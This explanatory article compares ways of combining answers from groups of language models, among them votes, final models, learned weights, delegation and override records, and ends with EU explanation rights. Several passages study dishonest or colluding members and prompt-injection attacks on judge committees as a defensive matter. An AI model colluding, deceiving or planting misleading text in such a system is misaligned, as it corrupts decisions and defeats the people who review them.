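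A fixed rule can also select a free-text answer without a final model. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested groups of ten recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, with two dishonest members. Their rule scores each answer by its total similarity to the six answers closest to it and returns the answer with the highest score. Two colluding members can give matching answers, but each answer's score still depends on its similarity to five honest ones. The attacks often misled a model that summarised all ten answers, but almost never succeeded against the rule, even when the attacker knew how it worked. The paper also proves a limit on how far the selected answer can be from the right one. The proof assumes that honest answers cluster around the right answer, so the limit may not hold if honest members share an error.

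### Altered questions and voting committees

An attacker who controls no member may still be able to alter the text that all members read. Maloyan's thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested such attacks on committees of models that judge other models' answers by vote. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed which of two answers won.

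| Judge | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable single model | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus, the least vulnerable single model | 42.9% |
| Committee of 3 | 39.4% |
| Committee of 5 | 26.8% |
| Committee of 7 | 19.3% |

Maloyan compares the committees with Gemma, the comparison that makes the improvement look largest. With margins of error of about seven points, committees of three models were not clearly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, but committees of seven cut its rate by more than half. Each single-model figure comes from 200 cases across four tasks, and the models are now outdated. The committees also mixed models from different families, and in preliminary experiments, committees from one family gained substantially less.

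The thesis also proves that an odd-sized committee keeps its verdict if more than half of its models give that verdict and would keep it under every permitted change to the input. However, the proof covers small changes, and the attacks inserted whole instructions or distracting passages. Maloyan attributes the measured gain to the fact that an attack tailored to one model only partly works on others. Even so, between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. An attack designed against the whole committee might succeed more often.

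In a stacked ensemble, the final model usually receives the question as well as the members' answers, so altered text in the question can affect it directly, even if it affects none of the members. This can't happen when a program counts votes, because the program doesn't process the question.

### When most members share an error

The guarantees depend on the number of bad members, and an honest model that makes the same mistake as the others counts as bad. If three of five members share an error, the vote returns that error. This is a practical concern because Kohli found that nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

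A final model could in principle correct such a case by recognising a correct minority answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often such an answer exists. Three models each answered 150 questions 16 times. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a final model that selected perfectly would have failed in the other 57%.

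Overriding the majority also turns some right results into wrong ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests a method that examines the members' reasoning. On school mathematics, it found the right answer in 65.35% of cases where only a minority had it, and kept it in 97.28% of cases where the majority had it. If m is the number of minority cases and M the number of majority cases, the method beats a vote when

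0.6535 × m > 0.0272 × M

or when m is more than about 4% of M. On competition problems, where the two rates were 81.82% and 91.67%, the threshold is about 10%. In the test with 16 answers, m was 12% of M, which would be enough in both cases if the rates carried over. The 81.82% may come from as few as 11 questions, however, and an ordinary judging model recovered far fewer minority answers.

If every member is wrong, the final model has to find the answer itself, and the members' answers make this harder. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a final model four shortened solutions and compared it with a new run that received only the question.

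| Correct solutions among the four | Final model | New run | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| At least two | 88.7% | about 60% | 96.0% |

When all the solutions are wrong, the final model does better than a vote, but it misses nearly half of the right answers that a new run would find. When exactly one is correct, the final model seems to do better than a new run, but the difference is too uncertain to confirm. When at least two are correct, the vote is best. An operator can't choose between the methods on this basis, because nobody knows how many solutions are correct until someone checks them.

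### What a reviewer would see

When a vote produces a wrong decision, a reviewer can tell from the ballots whether a suspect member's vote affected the result. If the result was 3 to 2, each of the three winning votes was necessary. If it was 4 to 1, no single member was responsible, and the reviewer should look for a shared error or an altered question. The reviewer can't tell from the ballots whether a member lied or made a mistake.

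In a stacked ensemble, the reviewer can read the misleading text but often can't establish how it affected the decision. In one record published by Wolf and colleagues, the task was to choose the word that does not describe a character in a story. The right answer was "selfish", but the final model returned "manipulative". Of the two honest second-layer members, one argued for "selfish" and the other reached no conclusion. The dishonest member cast doubt on both words but ended by calling "selfish" the less accurate one, which supports the right answer. A reviewer who knew which member was dishonest would probably blame it for the error, but its text doesn't clearly recommend "manipulative", and the final model gave no reason for its choice.

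Errors can be easier to trace in written results. In the gardening example, only one second-layer member had made the false claim, so a reviewer could find the source by searching the stored answers. A user who saw only the final answer could not trace the claim, because that answer mentioned recent research but left out the invented names and references that might have raised suspicion.

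## Designs that keep part of the decision traceable

Several designs fall between a plain vote and a final model that may return anything. They use a formula for part of the decision, and they differ in how much an outsider can recompute from the stored answers.

| Design | What an outsider can recompute | What still depends on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | The whole combining step | Nothing after the members answer |
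| Delegated votes | The whole combining step, given the similarity scores | How similar two pieces of reasoning are |
| A larger model only on disagreement | Which cases reach it, and the results of all the others | The result in the cases that reach it |
| Auditing the points of divergence | Where the members' reasoning splits, and who took each path | Which path is right |
| Selection only | Which member supplied the result | Why that member's answer won |
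| Override record | The result that a fixed rule would have given | The actual result |

### Learned weights

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StackingNet*, train a combiner on the members' past answers, as Wolpert did, but limit it to one weight per member. For ratings, the result is

result = w_1·y_1 + ... + w_k·y_k + b

where the ratings run from 0 to 1 and neither the weights nor the constant b can be negative. For example, suppose that three members rate a paper 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and b is 0.05. The result is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.70. If the first member had given 0.6 instead, the result would have been 0.60. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the formula can also correct members that are all too generous, as most of the models in the study were.

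Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, rated 4,000 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The researchers treated the human reviewers' average score as the right answer. The formula learned from only ten scored papers in each of four collections, yet its average error was smaller than that of any single model or the plain mean. More scored papers improved it only slightly.

For labels, the formula drops b and becomes a weighted vote. Training fits the weights to questions with known answers, and also favours members that tend to agree with the combined result. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on eight sets of questions with ten models from 2023 or earlier, using known answers for 10% of the questions. The learned weights beat a plain vote on six of the eight sets, and the average gain across all eight was 1.5 percentage points. Their largest loss, 1.7 points, was on law school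 admission questions, where all the models scored close to chance. They also beat the best single model on five sets.

The weights can also reveal a faulty member. When the researchers reversed the best model's answers or added a model that answered at random, checking the half of the members with the lowest weights nearly always found the faulty one. An outsider can recompute a decision with only the weights, but needs the training data to verify that the weights are correct.

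### Delegated votes

A vote can also take account of the members' reasoning without a final model. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had a small model answer each question 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer but keeps only part of its vote:

α = 1 − H

H measures how divided the group is, from 0 if all eight answers agree to nearly 1 if they are spread evenly over many options. The group passes the rest of its vote to other groups, in proportion to how similar their reasoning is. Those groups keep a share of what they receive and pass on the rest in the same way, until the whole vote is assigned to answers.

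On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong option, D, and six chose the right one, I. The D groups' arguments were unrelated to one another, while the I groups' arguments were similar. Of the votes the D groups gave away, 53.4% therefore went to the I groups, although these were only 6 of the 15 groups that each D group could give votes to. Option I won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for such reversals. If k groups support the majority answer and m support the minority answer, and the groups on each side behave alike, the minority wins when

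(k + m) × (r_A·λ_A − r_B·λ_B) > k − m

Here A is the majority and B the minority, r = (1 − α)/α is the ratio of the vote a side gives away to the vote it keeps, and λ is the share of the given-away vote that crosses to the other side. In the philosophy question, the left side of the condition is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, and the right side is 4. The condition simplifies the real calculation but predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions to which it applied. It also implies that a majority of 12 to 4 can't lose if its groups keep at least two-thirds of their votes.

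On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and the majority vote 40.7%. This comparison favours delegation, because it counts every tie between the 16 groups as an error for the vote, while delegation can break ties. One of the published successes is an eight-to-eight tie. A plain vote among all 128 answers would have fewer ties and be a better test.

Anyone with the answers and similarity scores can repeat the calculation, or leave out a group and see what changes. But the scores come from embeddings, and nobody can tell from an embedding why two arguments count as similar.

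### A larger model only on disagreement

A system can also use a simple rule to settle the cases where members that need little compute agree, and call a larger model for the rest. In *TriAgent*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for financial news with three members. VADER is a list of words with sentiment scores, FinBERT is a small model trained on financial text, and the third is a general language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each member scores a sentence from −1 to 1.

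If the scores from VADER and FinBERT are close, the system returns VADER's label. If they are far apart, it returns FinBERT's label, unless FinBERT and the language model also disagree strongly. In that case, the system puts the members' outputs through a further step, such as a review by the language model. The operator sets the thresholds.

| Setting | Sentences handled by the language model | F1 |
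|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.1% | 0.665 |
| Middle | 1.5% | 0.716 |
| Most thorough | 17.5% | 0.787 |
| Language model for every sentence | 100% | 0.809 |

With the most thorough setting, an outsider can recompute 82.5% of the decisions from the scores and thresholds, but F1 is 0.022 lower than when the language model is always used. FinBERT, a member that takes little compute, scored about 0.88 alone, which is better than the whole system. This is probably partly because the system returns VADER's label when the two members' scores are close. On those sentences, VADER's label was right 74.6% of the time and FinBERT's 96.4%. Their labels can differ because two close scores can still fall on different sides of the line between neutral and positive.

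The paper's main result comes from a different set-up, in which the language model reviews every sentence along with the outputs of VADER and FinBERT. This set-up reached an F1 of about 0.87, compared with 0.66 for a vote among three personas of one small model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing, because only the reviewing model received FinBERT's answer. That model may mostly have repeated the answer, and returning FinBERT's label directly would have been as accurate and easier to trace. On financial tweets, however, FinBERT scored 0.66, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.76 alone.

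A rule that calls the larger model only when the other members disagree also misses errors that those members share. For a sentence reporting that a company's net profit had halved, VADER and FinBERT gave positive scores of 0.44 and 0.53, apparently because of the word "profit". The scores differ by only 0.09, so the rule would not call the larger model. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly labelled the sentence negative when it worked alone, but got it wrong when it acted as a reviewer and had read the two scores.

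### The same idea for restaurant reviews

The figures from Niimi's second study show how a disagreement rule would divide 1,000 restaurant reviews, each rated by five members.

| The median decides if the members give | Settled by the median | Sent to a final model |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 225 | 775 |
| At most two different ratings | 553 | 447 |
| At most three different ratings | 980 | 20 |

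With a limit of two, anyone could recompute 553 of the 1,000 results. This traceability is the main benefit, because the reduction in model runs would be small, from 6,000 with a final model every time to 5,447.

The median was right on 762 of the 1,000 reviews. If the final model corrected 60 of the median's errors and changed 30 correct ratings to wrong ones, accuracy would rise from 76.2% to 79.2%. Nobody has tested whether a final model would do that well. Niimi's members returned only a digit, so a final model would have only the review and five numbers. In the 447 disputed cases, the operator could ask the members for reasons or use a stronger model.

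Counting the different ratings is a crude way to measure disagreement. It would leave 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 to the median but send 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 to the final model. Using the gap between the highest and lowest ratings would reverse this. A dishonest member could exploit either rule by returning an unusual rating, which would move the decision from the median to the less predictable final model. The operator could limit the damage by requiring the final model's result to stay within one star of the median.

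### Auditing the points where reasoning diverges

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes AgentAuditor, a system that asks a model smaller questions than "which answer is right?" A program splits each member's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar embeddings. This produces a tree in which members share a path until their reasoning differs. The program records which members took each branch.

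Where the members' solutions diverge, a model called the auditor receives the steps they share, the next few steps of each branch, and a list of the members that took each branch. It chooses a branch by checking facts, logic, assumptions and the conditions in the question, and the path it follows leads to the final answer. In one published example about pizzas, one branch mixed up quantities for different sizes and another counted a person, Kate, whom the problem did not mention. A reader can check these steps without working through every solution.

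The system was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four tests and four ways of organising the members. The gain was much smaller with stronger members. On school mathematics, where a majority vote among runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was already right 92% to 94% of the time, the gain was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Auditing used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for having a model judge the full solutions.

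An outsider can rebuild the tree from the stored texts and embeddings, but can't recompute the auditor's choice at a fork. The tree may also hide disagreements, because two steps that differ only in one number can have very similar embeddings and be merged. If several branches remain with different answers, the auditor can solve the problem itself and pick the answer that matches its own, but then the record of forks no longer explains the result.

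### A final model that may only select

A simpler restriction is to let the final model only select one member's answer, and to fall back on a fixed rule if its choice is invalid. Sakai and colleagues mention an early example, Universal Self-Consistency (2023), in which a language model picks the most coherent of several candidates.

Selection is more informative for written answers than for labels. If four members return the label "negative", naming one of them leaves out the other three, so the program should record every member that gave the chosen label.

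Selection can be less accurate than a majority vote. The AgentAuditor study also tested an ordinary judging model that read the members' full solutions, which is close to a selection-only design. On school mathematics, the judging model gave the right answer in 89.6% of cases where the majority had it, but in only 6.7% of cases where a minority had it. At those rates, it beats a vote only if a minority is right more than 1.5 times as often as the majority, which would be very unusual. On competition problems, the rates were 83.3% and 72.7%, so a minority would have to be right more than about 23% as often as the majority. The competition rates probably come from very few questions. Averaged over four tests, the judging model was slightly less accurate than the vote in three of the four ways of organising the members.

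### Storing the fixed-rule result beside the final one

An operator who wants an unrestricted final model can still calculate what a fixed rule would have returned and store both results. If they differ, the program flags the decision as an override. This takes almost no computation, and it doesn't affect accuracy because the final model's result still stands.

When the rule and the final model give the same result, the operator can justify the decision by the rule alone, whatever the final model's reasons were. When they differ, the operator knows the decision depended on the final model. The program needs a separate flag for cases where the rule gives no result, such as Xing's headline about Barclays, where "mixed" was the most common reading but not an allowed label.

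Over time, an operator could use the flags to check whether overrides help. Among cases where the right answer later becomes known, the operator would count how often the final model was right and the vote wrong, and how often the reverse was true. In Sakai and colleagues' results on the 8,099 questions without a large majority, delegation was right and the vote wrong 366 times, and the reverse was true 185 times. A more cautious version, which based each group's confidence on the variety of its reasoning, departed from the vote less often but did better when it did, with counts of 187 and 39.

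Small counts can mislead. If overrides were no better than the rule, a tally of 20 cases would still favour them by at least 15 to 5 about 2% of the time, and by at least 14 to 6 about 6% of the time. The operator should also check a random sample of decisions without an override, because the rule and the final model can make the same mistake.

### A record for one decision

The following invented record is for a restaurant review that praises the food but complains about an hour's wait. The system uses the median unless the members give three or more different ratings.

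| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | The full review and the rating instruction |
| Members | The model, version, prompt, temperature and seed of each run |
| Members' replies | The five full texts, including any invalid ones |
| Ratings | 4, 4, 3, 5, 4 |
| Rule, set before the run | Median; a final model decides if there are three or more different ratings |
| Rule's result | 4 |
| Reason for using the final model | Three different ratings |
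| Final model's input | The exact prompt, with the replies in the order sent, and the model, version and settings |
| Final model's output | The full reply, giving a rating of 3 |
| Result | 3, flagged as an override |
| Reruns | A rating of 3 in 17 of 20 runs with the members' replies, and in 16 of 20 without them |
| Later check | The reviewer's name and, if known, the right rating |

From this record, an outsider can confirm that the median was 4 and that the case had to go to the final model. The final model's 3 can't be recomputed, but the reruns suggest that it came mainly from the model's own reading of the review, since the members' replies made little difference. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. Forty extra calls per decision may be too many for routine use, so an operator could reserve the reruns for overrides and complaints. They should be done soon after the decision, because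 companies replace and withdraw their models.

### The legal duty to explain

An ensemble could help to decide who gets a job or a loan, and the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some such decisions. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, sets out the conditions. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and other laws can create further exceptions.

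The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The article doesn't require that anyone be able to recompute the result. A deployer that uses a median can describe the system's role exactly, but may have little to say about the main elements if the members returned only digits. If a final model decides, the deployer can quote its reasons, but these may omit something that changed the decision.

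The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent one.

It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act generally began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives Article 86 no later date. But the amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed until December 2, 2027 most of the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a deployer could argue that its duty under Article 86 has no practical effect until then.
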